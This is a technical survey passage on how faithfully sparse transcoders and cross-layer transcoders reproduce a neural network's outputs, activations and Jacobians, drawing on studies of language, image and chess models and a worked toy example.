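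Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, reported a far higher figure. They studied how Qwen-3 models handle an AI agent's memory, which stores facts from one conversation for use in later ones. The process has three stages: Write extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact, and Read answers a question from the store. When PLTs replaced the MLPs in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, top-1 match was 98.7% and the average KL over the 100 highest-scoring tokens was 0.0004. Top-1 match for the larger models was between 97.3% and 98.7%.

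The test used 50 prompts per stage for each model, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches out of 150. Mao and colleagues scored one token per prompt, after the prompt had already begun the answer in a fixed data format. For Manage, the next token starts one of four permitted commands. For Write, the prompt already includes the word "User", and the model continues a sentence about that person. Near-ties between tokens are probably much rarer at these positions than in the 18-layer test, where the selection of passages was meant to keep them.

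Mao and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back to their local replacement model when they trace circuits, but they do not specify whether they also did this in the fidelity test. If the errors were included, agreement was almost guaranteed, and rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic might explain the two mismatches. If they were not, a KL of 0.0004 after replacing all 28 MLPs would be a remarkable result.

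The two percentages are therefore not comparable. One comes from a full replacement on prompts selected for uncertainty. The other comes from a replacement whose type is unclear, at constrained positions in three prompt templates, with a different network and kind of transcoder. The percentages give no evidence that PLTs reproduce outputs better than CLTs, and in the one direct comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the CLTs did better.

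### From matching outputs to a missing circuit

Mao and colleagues also use the 98.7% match to interpret a null result. In the 0.6B model, they set to zero the ten features that recurred most across their Manage graphs, and compared the change in the probability of the model's top token with the change from setting random features to zero. The difference was 0.259. For Write and Read, the differences were 0.004 and 0.012, neither distinguishable from zero, whereas in the 4B model they were 0.697 and 0.374. They conclude that circuitry for routing memories appears in smaller models than detectable circuitry for the content does. A poor transcoder could also produce the null result in the 0.6B model, but they argue that the 98.7% match excludes this, "ruling out decomposition quality".

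The argument fails if the errors were added back, because the outputs would then match even if the transcoders had missed the content computation entirely. Even for a full replacement the argument is weak, because a transcoder can reproduce an output while spreading the computation over so many features that no ten of them matter much. Mao and colleagues found evidence of such spreading in the larger models. In the 8B model, for example, the Write effect grew from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with a hundred. They report this sweep for the 4B, 8B and 14B models but not for the 0.6B model, where it would most help to interpret the null result. Their transcoders also have the same number of features in every model, which comes to 160 per residual-stream dimension in the 0.6B model and 32 in the 14B model. The smaller model's features might therefore be more specialised and less likely to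 recur across prompts.

Mao and colleagues traced only prompts on which the 0.6B model had succeeded, so something in the model must produce the content. It could be in attention, which their method holds fixed, and they restrict "no detectable signal" to the MLP pathway. It could also be in the reconstruction errors or in a diffuse set of features. A high output match is compatible with all three possibilities.

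Other results in the study support the conclusion better. The 14B model uses the same especially sparse type of transcoder as the 0.6B model, and its Write effect was 0.351, so that type of transcoder does not by itself hide the circuit. The pattern also recurred in Google's Gemma 3 models, whose transcoders were trained separately. In the 1B model, the effect was 0.27 for Manage and about 0.05 for Write and Read. Ablating more features in the 0.6B model and measuring the influence of its error nodes would test the remaining explanations directly.

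### When KL and reconstruction error disagree

In Shabalin and Piotrowski's neuron experiment, pruned neurons with a trained linear map had lower KL than transcoders but higher reconstruction error. The map accounts for the lower KL. Without it, the neurons had high KL as well, which is consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that transcoders outperform thresholded neurons.

The correction replaces the pruned MLP's output $y$ with $W y + b$, where $W$ starts as the identity matrix. Multiplying by $W$ only changes each neuron's output direction, so the same few neurons are active as before. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained $W$ and $b$ for 10,000 steps and found the same advantage on KL in other models.

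Another variant adds a second linear map directly from the MLP's input to its output. Across models, the transcoders' reconstruction error fell between that of neurons with only the first map and that of neurons with both. But the second map is a dense path that bypasses the neurons, so it reduces the error by moving part of the computation out of the units that a researcher would read. Neither KL nor reconstruction error measures how much of the computation has moved.

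The comparison does not show that neurons are the better units, because only the neurons were trained on KL. A fair comparison would give the transcoders the same correction. The result does show that neither reconstruction error nor KL is enough for choosing a replacement model. Reconstruction error counts mistakes that hardly affect the output. Selecting by KL alone is risky because training on final outputs allows a correction in one layer to offset an error from another. This loosens the layer-by-layer constraint that Olah gave as a reason to expect transcoders to find the right mechanism. The replacement score, which is the share of a graph's influence that does not come from error nodes, gives a different ranking. At 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's published transcoders for Gemma 3 scored higher on it than the pruned neurons did.

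### Outputs of pruned circuits

Researchers usually want to read only a few dozen features, so the output of a heavily pruned replacement is often more relevant than the output of the full one. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measured the pruned output for CLTs on two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. One task was indirect object identification, in which a model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other involved Python docstrings, the descriptions that programmers attach to functions.

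For each prompt, Chen and colleagues kept a fixed number of feature activations. They ranked candidates by the difference in activation between the prompt and a corrupted version, multiplied by a gradient-based estimate of the effect on the output. Their best method also favoured features that had more effect together than separately. On the name task, KL at the last token was 1.22 for Llama with 50 activations and 0.85 with 200. For Gemma, it was 0.82 with 50 and 0.52 with 200. A KL of 0.85 means that the circuit's probabilities for the network's tokens are too low by a factor of about 2.3 on average.

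They also report a score called faithfulness:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset)}{\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, computed for the circuit $C$, a fully corrupted baseline $\emptyset$ and the full model $M$. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully recovers the model's preference for one answer over the other. With 200 activations, the average score was 0.43 for Llama and 0.55 for Gemma, with a standard deviation of 0.46 across Gemma's prompts. Despite its name, the score measures a narrow kind of output agreement. The formula uses only two logits, so a circuit could score 1 while giving most of its probability to a third word.

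The selection was still far better than chance, since it took about 4,000 activations drawn at random from the active ones to match the KL of 100 selected ones. Chen and colleagues also found that setting a single feature to zero often had no effect on the output, which they attribute to redundancy among CLT features. Small ablations are therefore a poor guide to what a replacement model uses, which is another reason for caution about the missing circuits in the 0.6B model.

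### Output tests in image models

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos et al., 2026) replaced MLPs in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of the class names. CLIP's vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats each as a token. An additional class token collects information from the patches, and its final vector becomes the image's embedding. The table gives classification accuracy (%) on two image datasets after replacing the MLPs for all tokens in the last few layers or in all 12, letting errors accumulate.

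| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100, PLTs | CIFAR-100, CLTs | ImageNet-100, PLTs | ImageNet-100, CLTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| Last 2 | 61.48 | 61.20 | 80.74 | 80.58 |
| Last 5 | 61.10 | 62.08 | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| Last 9 | 56.16 | 54.84 | 76.54 | 75.36 |
| All 12 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

The damage appears once the replacement extends into the earlier layers. PLTs did slightly better than CLTs when all 12 MLPs were replaced, the reverse of the ranking on the 18-layer language model. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used CLTs to replace all 12 MLPs for the class token only, CIFAR-100 accuracy was practically unchanged at 61.74%. This test is much easier because every patch token still passes through the original MLPs.

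Accuracy is also a looser measure than top-1 match, because it compares each model's predictions with the correct labels rather than with the other model's predictions. Two classifiers with accuracies of 61.65% and 61.74% could agree on 99.9% of images or on as few as 23.4%, depending on whether they classify the same images correctly. Where accuracy rose, as it did with CLTs in the last five layers, the replacement must have changed some of the original model's predictions.

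Chatzoudis and colleagues report KL only for replacing the final MLP, where it was between 0.007 and 0.011. Even the lower value is well above the 0.0004 that Mao and colleagues report for 28 MLPs, though the models and outputs differ too much for more than a rough comparison. On a third dataset, COCO, removing the most influential source layer from the CLT's reconstruction raised KL from 0.010 to 0.162, while accuracy, which depends only on the top answer, barely fell, from 43.26% to 42.98%.

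Image generators have no next-token probabilities to compare. *DifFRACT* compares transcoders and SAEs by reconstruction error, and its local replacement leaves the image unchanged by construction. People judge the finished images to assess the effects of intervening on particular features, but these trials also provide a rough check on outputs because the transcoder replaces the MLP that contains the altered feature. In one experiment, the researchers suppressed a single feature for the colour red, and an annotator blind to the condition found the object intact in all 240 images. This result covers only one substituted MLP and a coarse property of the image. A test of the full replacement would compare images generated by both models from the same prompt and starting noise. This would be a demanding test because the generator works in several steps, and errors from each would carry into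 the next.

### What an output score can rule out

A good output score from a full replacement supports a claim about its behaviour on inputs like those tested, and testing more inputs makes that claim more precise. For example, two mismatches in 150 prompts are consistent with a true mismatch rate of nearly 5% on similar prompts. Averages can also hide rare failures. A replacement that goes badly wrong on one prompt in 100,000 will have almost the same mean KL as one that never does.

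A bad score can support a firmer conclusion than a good one. A single mismatch too large to be rounding error proves that at least one layer of the replacement computes a different function from the network's. The 50% result of Ameisen and colleagues therefore shows that their features, without error terms, do not fully account for the network's predictions on the half of the prompts where the predictions differed. Replacing different ranges of layers, as Chatzoudis and colleagues did, can then narrow down where the mismatch arises.

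Some paths in the replacement may be correct even when its final output does not match the original model's. A correct path may have too weak an effect, as in the small network with the halved second layer, or errors elsewhere may outweigh it.

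## Agreement of intermediate activations

Comparing intermediate activations tests the layers of a replacement one by one, rather than all at once as a comparison of final outputs does. Testing each layer makes errors easier to locate and limits the ways a transcoder can reach the right values.

### Scoring each layer on the network's own activations

To score a set of transcoders, researchers run the original network on text held out from training and store the input $x^{\ell}$ and output $y^{\ell}$ of every MLP. They give each transcoder the stored input and compare its prediction with the stored output. They then usually average the result over layers:

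$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{1}{L_{\max}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L_{\max}} \mathrm{FVU}^{\ell}.$$

Each transcoder therefore starts from a correct input, however badly the earlier ones did. In a full replacement model, the transcoder receives the replacement's own residual stream $\tilde{x}^{\ell}$ instead. Writing $T^{\ell}$ for a per-layer transcoder, the difference between its output and the network's is

$$T^{\ell}(\tilde{x}^{\ell}) - y^{\ell} = \big[\,T^{\ell}(x^{\ell}) - y^{\ell}\,\big] + \big[\,T^{\ell}(\tilde{x}^{\ell}) - T^{\ell}(x^{\ell})\,\big].$$

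The first bracket is the error that the reconstruction score measures. The second is the transcoder's response to errors from earlier layers, which the score leaves out.

*DifFRACT* includes both kinds of test for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The generator processes image patches and prompt tokens in separate streams, and the researchers trained a transcoder for each stream in 16 layers. When scored separately, the transcoders left 4% to 30% of the variance unexplained in the image stream and about 0.1% to 1% in the text stream. The researchers then replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders, without error constants, and generated images from 512 prompts. The cosine similarity between the original and replacement models' final latents, the arrays of numbers that the generator decodes into pictures, averaged 0.78. The images kept their overall composition and object placement, but textures,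 small objects and sharp edges differed.

### Reconstruction figures and the label "faithfulness"

Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLTs had errors of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures are averages over layers, so they can hide large differences between layers.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports FVU for every layer of CLTs trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. With ten active features per token in every layer, FVU was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last layer, with an average of 27.6%. The paper's new method instead sets a total of 360 active features per token and lets training divide them among the layers. This moved features towards the difficult middle layers but lowered FVU there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and the average fell to 27.1%.

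The choice of test data also affects the figure. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with unusually large activations in both training and evaluation, and almost all of these were the first token of a sequence. A replacement model running on a whole prompt still has to process the first token.

Larger transcoders reduce the error slowly. In the same study, doubling the number of features lowered FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number of features active per token lowered it by about 9%. If the trend for total features continued well beyond the range tested, halving FVU would take about 76 times as many features.

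Some researchers call this kind of score "faithfulness". Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a version of Leela Chess Zero that chooses moves without searching ahead. The network treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. Lin and colleagues replaced its MLPs with transcoders and its attention layers with Lorsas, which split attention into thousands of simple units, of which only 30 are active on each square. An appendix on the "faithfulness" of these replacement layers reports two measures:

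$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y \rVert}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}.$$

On randomly sampled positions, every module had an error ratio below 0.3 and an explained variance above 0.6. The error ratio compares lengths, so a ratio of 0.3 corresponds to a squared error of roughly 9% of the output's average squared size. An explained variance of 0.6 means that the squared error is 40% of the output's variance. If a module were at both limits, its output would be mostly a constant vector, the same for every square of every board, and much of the transcoder's low error ratio would come from reproducing that constant.

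The label therefore covers the outputs of individual modules, given correct inputs, on ordinary chess positions. It does not cover the moves the network would choose with all its modules replaced, or whether each module depends on its input in the right way. Lin and colleagues also have causal evidence for their account of particular moves, which a low reconstruction error could not have supplied. They obtained it by altering features inside the original network and letting its own layers compute the effects. *DifFRACT* also uses "faithfulness" for reconstruction error when it compares transcoders with SAEs.

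*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, reports an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the small language models GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The table compares the reconstruction figures, all of which were measured by giving the replacement layers the network's own activations.

| Source | Network | Replacement layers | Share of output left unexplained | Active features per token |
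|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT | 21.7% | 235 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT | 27.1% | 360 over all layers |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | about 20–30% | not given as a number |
| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1[schnell], image stream | PLTs | 4–30%, by layer | 82–605 in each layer |
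| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1[schnell], text stream | PLTs | 0.1–1.1%, by layer | 23–394 in each layer |
| Lin and colleagues | Leela Chess Zero | PLTs and Lorsas | below 40% in every module | 30 in each module |

### Why matching every step constrains the mechanism

Low reconstruction error is still better evidence about mechanism than matching outputs alone. A replacement that matches the network's activations at every layer cannot compute something different at layer 3 and correct it at layer 4, so any difference in mechanism must occur within a single layer.

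Olah compares matching intermediate activations to requiring sorting algorithms to match in memory after every step. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring items that are out of order. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining item and swaps it into place. Both always return the correct list, so they can't be told apart by their outputs. But starting from 3, 2, 1, bubble sort passes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 before reaching 1, 2, 3, while selection sort needs only one swap. A program that had to hold the same list as bubble sort after every swap could not be using selection sort.

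The argument applies more strongly to PLTs than to CLTs. A PLT has to reconstruct each MLP's output from that MLP's own input. A CLT feature that reads the stream at layer 1 can supply part of the output at layer 10, so the CLT applies one nonlinearity where the network may have applied ten. The activation at layer 10 is right, but the CLT may have computed it in fewer steps than the network did. The small replacement R4 had this fault because it computed $y$ directly from $x$, while the network computed $y$ from $h$.

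### Four limits of the argument

The first limit is that agreement depends on the inputs tested. If the starting list is 3, 1, 2, bubble sort and selection sort both pass through 1, 3, 2 and then reach 1, 2, 3. Comparing memory states can distinguish the two algorithms only on lists where their steps differ. Likewise, a transcoder's training text may contain few inputs that distinguish the MLP's mechanism from another one. Olah describes a transcoder for the absolute-value function that diverges from the original mechanism within one layer by memorising a repeated input.

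Another problem is that the sorting argument assumes an exact match at every step, while the CLTs for language models in the table leave between a tenth and a third of the output unexplained. Many more sorting algorithms would qualify if a fifth of the memory could be wrong after each step. The constraint is weakest in the middle layers of models like Qwen3-8B, where the error is largest. The match improves slowly with size, which suggests that adding features will not soon make it close to exact.

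Transcoders trained to reconstruct the same activations can also learn different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of the same size from different random starting points and looked for features with a close match in another run. With about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a match, and they accounted for 29.6% of feature activations. With a million features, about 22,000 had a match, and they accounted for 13.7%. Many of the matched features corresponded to individual neurons of the original MLP. The remaining features depended on the run, so the target activations do not determine which features a researcher will find. The runs may still have learned nearly the same input-output function, because two transcoders can divide nearly the same function into different features.

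Ameisen and colleagues raise the most general objection, that even a CLT with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a different function from the network's, and could then have large errors on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that broad training data and matching at every layer reduce this risk, but say that neither removes it. They check mechanisms afterwards by perturbing features.

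One of their examples shows reconstruction failing on an unusual input. Someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what activated the features for refusal. The large error on the prompt makes this failure visible, but a transcoder could also have the wrong mechanism with no error on the prompt to reveal it.

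### Exact agreement from any transcoder

A local replacement model adds its reconstruction errors back as constants, so it matches the network on its own prompt whatever its transcoders do. Even if $T^{\ell}$ is an arbitrary function, it cancels out:

$$T^{\ell}(x^{\ell}) + \varepsilon^{\ell} = T^{\ell}(x^{\ell}) + \big[\,y^{\ell} - T^{\ell}(x^{\ell})\,\big] = y^{\ell}.$$

A "transcoder" that always returned zero would do as well as a perfect one. The error constants would then simply be the MLP outputs.

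In practice, the local replacement differs from the original model only through rounding errors. *DifFRACT* used the local replacement for one of the generator's four steps at a time and compared the final latents. Cosine similarity was 1.000 when the last step was replaced and 0.985 when the first was, which left three more steps that could amplify the rounding errors. The generator is therefore sensitive even to tiny errors, but transcoder errors must account for most of the fall to 0.78 in the full replacement.

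Matching activations in a local replacement model is a check that the code works. Transcoder quality affects only the error constants, and so how much of the attribution graph leads back to error nodes.

### Computing the completeness and replacement scores

In terms of the influence matrix $B$, with $t$ for the output logit and $E$ for the set of token embeddings, the two scores are

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}.$$

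Here $f_v$ is the share of the direct input to a feature or logit $v$ that comes from tokens and features. Zhuo and colleagues give the logit a weight of 1.

Consider a graph with one token, two features, one error node and one logit. The error node supplies half the input to feature 2.

| Node | Direct inputs | After rescaling | Influence on the logit | Share of input not from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
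| Feature 1 | token: 3 | token: 1 | $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ | 1 |
| Feature 2 | feature 1: 2; error: 2 | feature 1: 0.5; error: 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Logit | feature 1: −1; feature 2: 4 | feature 1: 0.2; feature 2: 0.8 | 1 (by convention) | 1 |

All of feature 1's input comes from the token, so the token's influence on the logit is also 0.6, and this is the replacement score. The error node has the remaining $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The completeness score is

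$$\frac{0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1}{0.6 + 0.8 + 1} = \frac{2.0}{2.4} \approx 0.83.$$

Completeness is higher because it gives feature 2 credit for the explained half of its input and full credit to the other two nodes.

### Why CLTs score higher than PLTs

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the 18-layer model completes a sentence with the word "telephone". When the CLT and PLTs each have 10 million features, the CLT graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the PLT graph. These figures describe two pruned graphs of one prompt, but switching from PLTs to CLTs also produced the largest improvement in scores across 260 short text passages.

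Completeness is nearly the same in the two graphs, so errors supply about a fifth of the input to an important node in both. Path length probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores. For another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. A path that kept 80% of its influence at each of 2.3 steps would retain about 60% overall, and one that kept 78% at each of 3.7 steps would retain about 40%, close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

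A CLT can therefore score higher because its features skip layers, even if it doesn't reconstruct each node's input any better. Skipping layers helps readers by giving them fewer steps to follow, but the score would be the same whether or not the network itself skips those layers.

The scores also depend on how many features are active and how heavily researchers prune the graph. Zhuo and colleagues compared CLTs on 100 prompts:

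| How the CLT limits active features | Active per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold for each feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| 360 shared among layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The CLT with learned thresholds had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid errors. The two measures also weight errors differently, because FVU counts an error in any direction, while an error affects a graph only to the extent that it changes active features or the output logits.

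Pruning lowers the scores because the influence of removed nodes counts as error. For an acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95, both higher than those for Qwen3-8B, although the reconstruction errors are similar. But its networks have far fewer layers in which errors can accumulate, and its prompts may be easier because Zhuo and colleagues excluded prompts with trivial continuations when testing Qwen3-8B.

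### Explained by features, but not necessarily used by the network

A low score limits what a graph can explain, because the missing influence comes from nodes that no one can interpret. A high score does not establish that the network uses the features in the graph. Every edge comes from the transcoders' weights and from values recorded in one run of the network, without a second run in which something is changed. The score therefore cannot detect a feature that has the right activation for the wrong reason, such as the earlier one that read $A$ when the MLP read $B$.

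Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph built from all of an MLP's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because there is nothing left to reconstruct. This graph uses the network's actual components, but has too many of them to read. R4 also scores 1.0, although its short, readable path does not exist in the network.

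## Agreement of local gradients

A transcoder that matches a layer's output at one input may still respond differently from the layer when that input changes. A layer's Jacobian describes its response to very small changes in every direction. Attribution graphs depend on the transcoder's Jacobian, because an effect that passes through a transcoder is the change in its input multiplied by that Jacobian. If the Jacobian is wrong, the graph's edges have the wrong strengths, even if the reconstruction error is low.

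### The Jacobian of a transcoder

In the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, a feature's activation is the ReLU of a weighted sum of the inputs. ReLU has a slope of 1 where a feature is active and 0 where it isn't, so inactive features drop out of the derivative. Writing $e_i$ for the encoder vector of feature $i$, $d_i$ for its decoder vector and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for the set of features active on input $x$, the Jacobian is

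$$J_T(x) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}(x)} d_i\, e_i^{\top} .$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number in $d_i$ times the $b$-th number in $e_i$. Multiplying it by a small change $\delta$ in the input gives $d_i\,(e_i \cdot \delta)$, so the feature responds to the change along its encoder vector and shifts the output along its decoder vector. The size of the activation does not appear, so the Jacobian stays constant while the same features are active. The formula also holds for JumpReLU, except at the threshold, where the activation jumps and has no derivative.

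### Distance and alignment

The most direct comparison subtracts one Jacobian from the other and adds up the squares of all the entries. This is the squared Frobenius distance, $\lVert J_M - J_T \rVert_F^2$, where $J_M$ is the Jacobian of the original MLP. It is expensive to compute in full. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, where the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries for every token. Olah therefore proposes an estimate that uses random vectors:

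$$\lVert J_M - J_T \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_M v - J_T v \rVert^2 .$$

$D = J_M - J_T$ is the difference between the Jacobians. If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of $\lVert Dv \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $D$, because the cross terms average to zero. For random vectors of length 1, the expected value must be multiplied by the number of input dimensions to give the same sum. Standard software can compute $J_M v$ and $J_T v$ efficiently because it doesn't need to build either Jacobian.

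Jacobian alignment divides out the size of both matrices:

$$\cos(J_M, J_T) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}(x)} d_i^{\top} J_M\, e_i}{\lVert J_M \rVert_F\, \lVert J_T \rVert_F} .$$

Each term in the numerator measures how far the MLP's output moves along the decoder vector of feature $i$ when we nudge the MLP's input along that feature's encoder vector. A feature raises the alignment to the extent that the MLP also connects these two directions.

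An alignment score makes the error look smaller than it is. If we scale $J_T$ by the constant that brings it closest to $J_M$, a fraction $1 - \cos^2$ of the squared norm of $J_M$ remains unexplained, where $\cos$ is the alignment score. An alignment of 0.9 leaves 19% unexplained, and an alignment of 0.3 leaves 91%.

### Why the Jacobian can stand in for the weights

Layers that compute the same function have the same Jacobian, even if their weights differ. Olah therefore describes the Jacobian, as a function across data points, as a natural canonical form of the weights. This is easiest to see in an ordinary ReLU layer, where $J_M$ is also a sum of outer products, one for each active neuron. When the input crosses the boundary at which a single neuron becomes active, the Jacobian changes by exactly that neuron's outer product. The Jacobians at many points therefore contain the neurons' connections,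 in a form free of arbitrary choices, and show which neurons are active together.

Jacobians need to be compared across data points because the Jacobian at a single point gives only the sum of the active features' contributions, and many sets of features have the same sum. For example, the three-by-three identity matrix equals $\sum_i q_i q_i^{\top}$ for any three perpendicular vectors $q_i$ of length 1. A transcoder whose features point along the wrong three axes could therefore match a layer's Jacobian exactly wherever all three are active, and the mismatch would appear only where some of them are off.

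In an ordinary language model, researchers do not know which features a transcoder ought to learn. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem with a network whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of one fixed vector for each of a few active neurons, which gives the right decoder vectors in advance. The transcoder's normalised error was 3.8 times lower than an SAE's, and the average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest decoder vector was 52.6% higher. This comparison covers only the decoder side of each outer product. The cosine between two outer products is the product of the cosines on the two sides,

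$$\cos(d e^{\top}, d' e'^{\top}) = \cos(d, d')\,\cos(e, e'),$$

so a decoder match of 0.7, for example, would limit the match between a feature and a neuron to 0.7 even if the encoder were perfect.

### The absolute-value toy model

Olah's toy model shows how training can produce a transcoder with good outputs and bad gradients. The original network has one layer, which returns the absolute value of every entry of its input:

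$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The mechanism is fully known. It uses two neurons for each entry, and the entries do not interact. Each entry of a training input has a fixed probability of being a random number between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero. A transcoder trained on these data learns the original neurons almost exactly. Olah used the tanh sparsity penalty because transcoders trained with the plain sum of activations as the penalty tended to use their spare capacity for duplicate features.

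Olah then replaced some of the training inputs with one fixed point,

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots).$$

With 5% of the data at $p$, the transcoder learned a new feature,

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants set by training. It activates on $p$ and writes $p$, and Olah calls it a "datapoint feature". The features for the first three entries also rotated so that they no longer activated on $p$. Such a feature would be correct if the original network had memorised $p$. This network has no special treatment for $p$, so the memorisation belongs only to the transcoder.

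This happens only if the training data repeats a point $p$ and the training objective rewards sparsity. The true mechanism needs three active features on $p$, whereas the datapoint feature handles it alone, so the transcoder uses two fewer active features each time $p$ appears. Olah varied both conditions and measured memorisation. The measure is the length of a feature's output at $p$ along the direction of $p$, minus the output's largest value on any one of the three entries, with negative results counted as zero. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 0.73, and one that writes only to the first entry scores 0. The total depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

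Three dimensions are enough to work through the gradients. Take $p = (1, 1, 1)$ and a transcoder in which only the feature $p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$ is active there. Since $p \cdot p = 3$, the activation is 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1), which is exactly right. The network's Jacobian at $p$ is the identity matrix, because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder's Jacobian is $p\,p^{\top}$, a matrix of nine ones. If we raise the first input by 0.1, the network's first output rises by 0.1 and the others stay put, while all three of the transcoder's outputs rise by 0.1. The alignment is

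$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1}{\sqrt{3} \times \sqrt{9}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58 .$$

The table compares this feature with two alternatives.

| Active at $p$ | Output at $p$ | Jacobian at $p$ | Squared distance from the network's Jacobian | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | (1, 1, 1) | identity | 0 | 1 |
| $p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$ | (1, 1, 1) | every entry 1 | 6 | 0.58 |
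| $p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x / 3)$ | (1, 1, 1) | every entry 1/3 | 2 | 0.58 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, written to $y_1$ only | (1, 0, 0) | 1 in the top left corner, 0 elsewhere | 2 | 0.58 |

The last feature is one of the network's own neurons. It is correct but leaves out the other two. The datapoint features reproduce every output, but through connections that the network lacks. All three have the same alignment, so the score cannot distinguish an incomplete account from a false one. Telling them apart requires examining individual entries of the Jacobian, or what happens away from $p$.

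Adding the squared Frobenius distance to the training loss removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three entries were still slightly rotated. Olah describes these results as preliminary and asks readers to hold the claims with low confidence. The toy model shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common in language models. Its two conditions do hold in language models in some form, since all the transcoders discussed here are trained for sparsity and ordinary text contains many repeated phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched Gemma 3 4B for features that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The best transcoder feature for a pair had that pair in its top example 75.6% of the time, while individual neurons almost never did. These features might reflect something the MLP computes, or they might be datapoint features for popular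 phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how far the model itself represents them.

Training on gradients is older than transcoders. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) used it to train one network to imitate another, and showed that it is equivalent to matching outputs after adding small random noise to the inputs. A transcoder could satisfy such a penalty artificially, using features with large weights and very negative biases. Such a feature can be barely active, and so add little to a sparsity penalty that sums activations, yet add a large term to the Jacobian. Olah compares this to gradient masking, a problem in research on adversarial attacks, where *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that deprive attackers of useful gradients without removing the underlying weakness. The tanh penalty helps because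 it is closer to a count of active features. Even so, training on Jacobian distance makes a good score at the training points weaker evidence of a shared mechanism.

### The limit that sparsity sets

A transcoder with few active features cannot match most Jacobians well, whatever its features are. Each active feature contributes one outer product to the transcoder's Jacobian. An outer product has rank 1, meaning it can move the output in only one direction, so a transcoder with $k$ active features has a Jacobian of rank at most $k$. The MLP's Jacobian can have a much higher rank.

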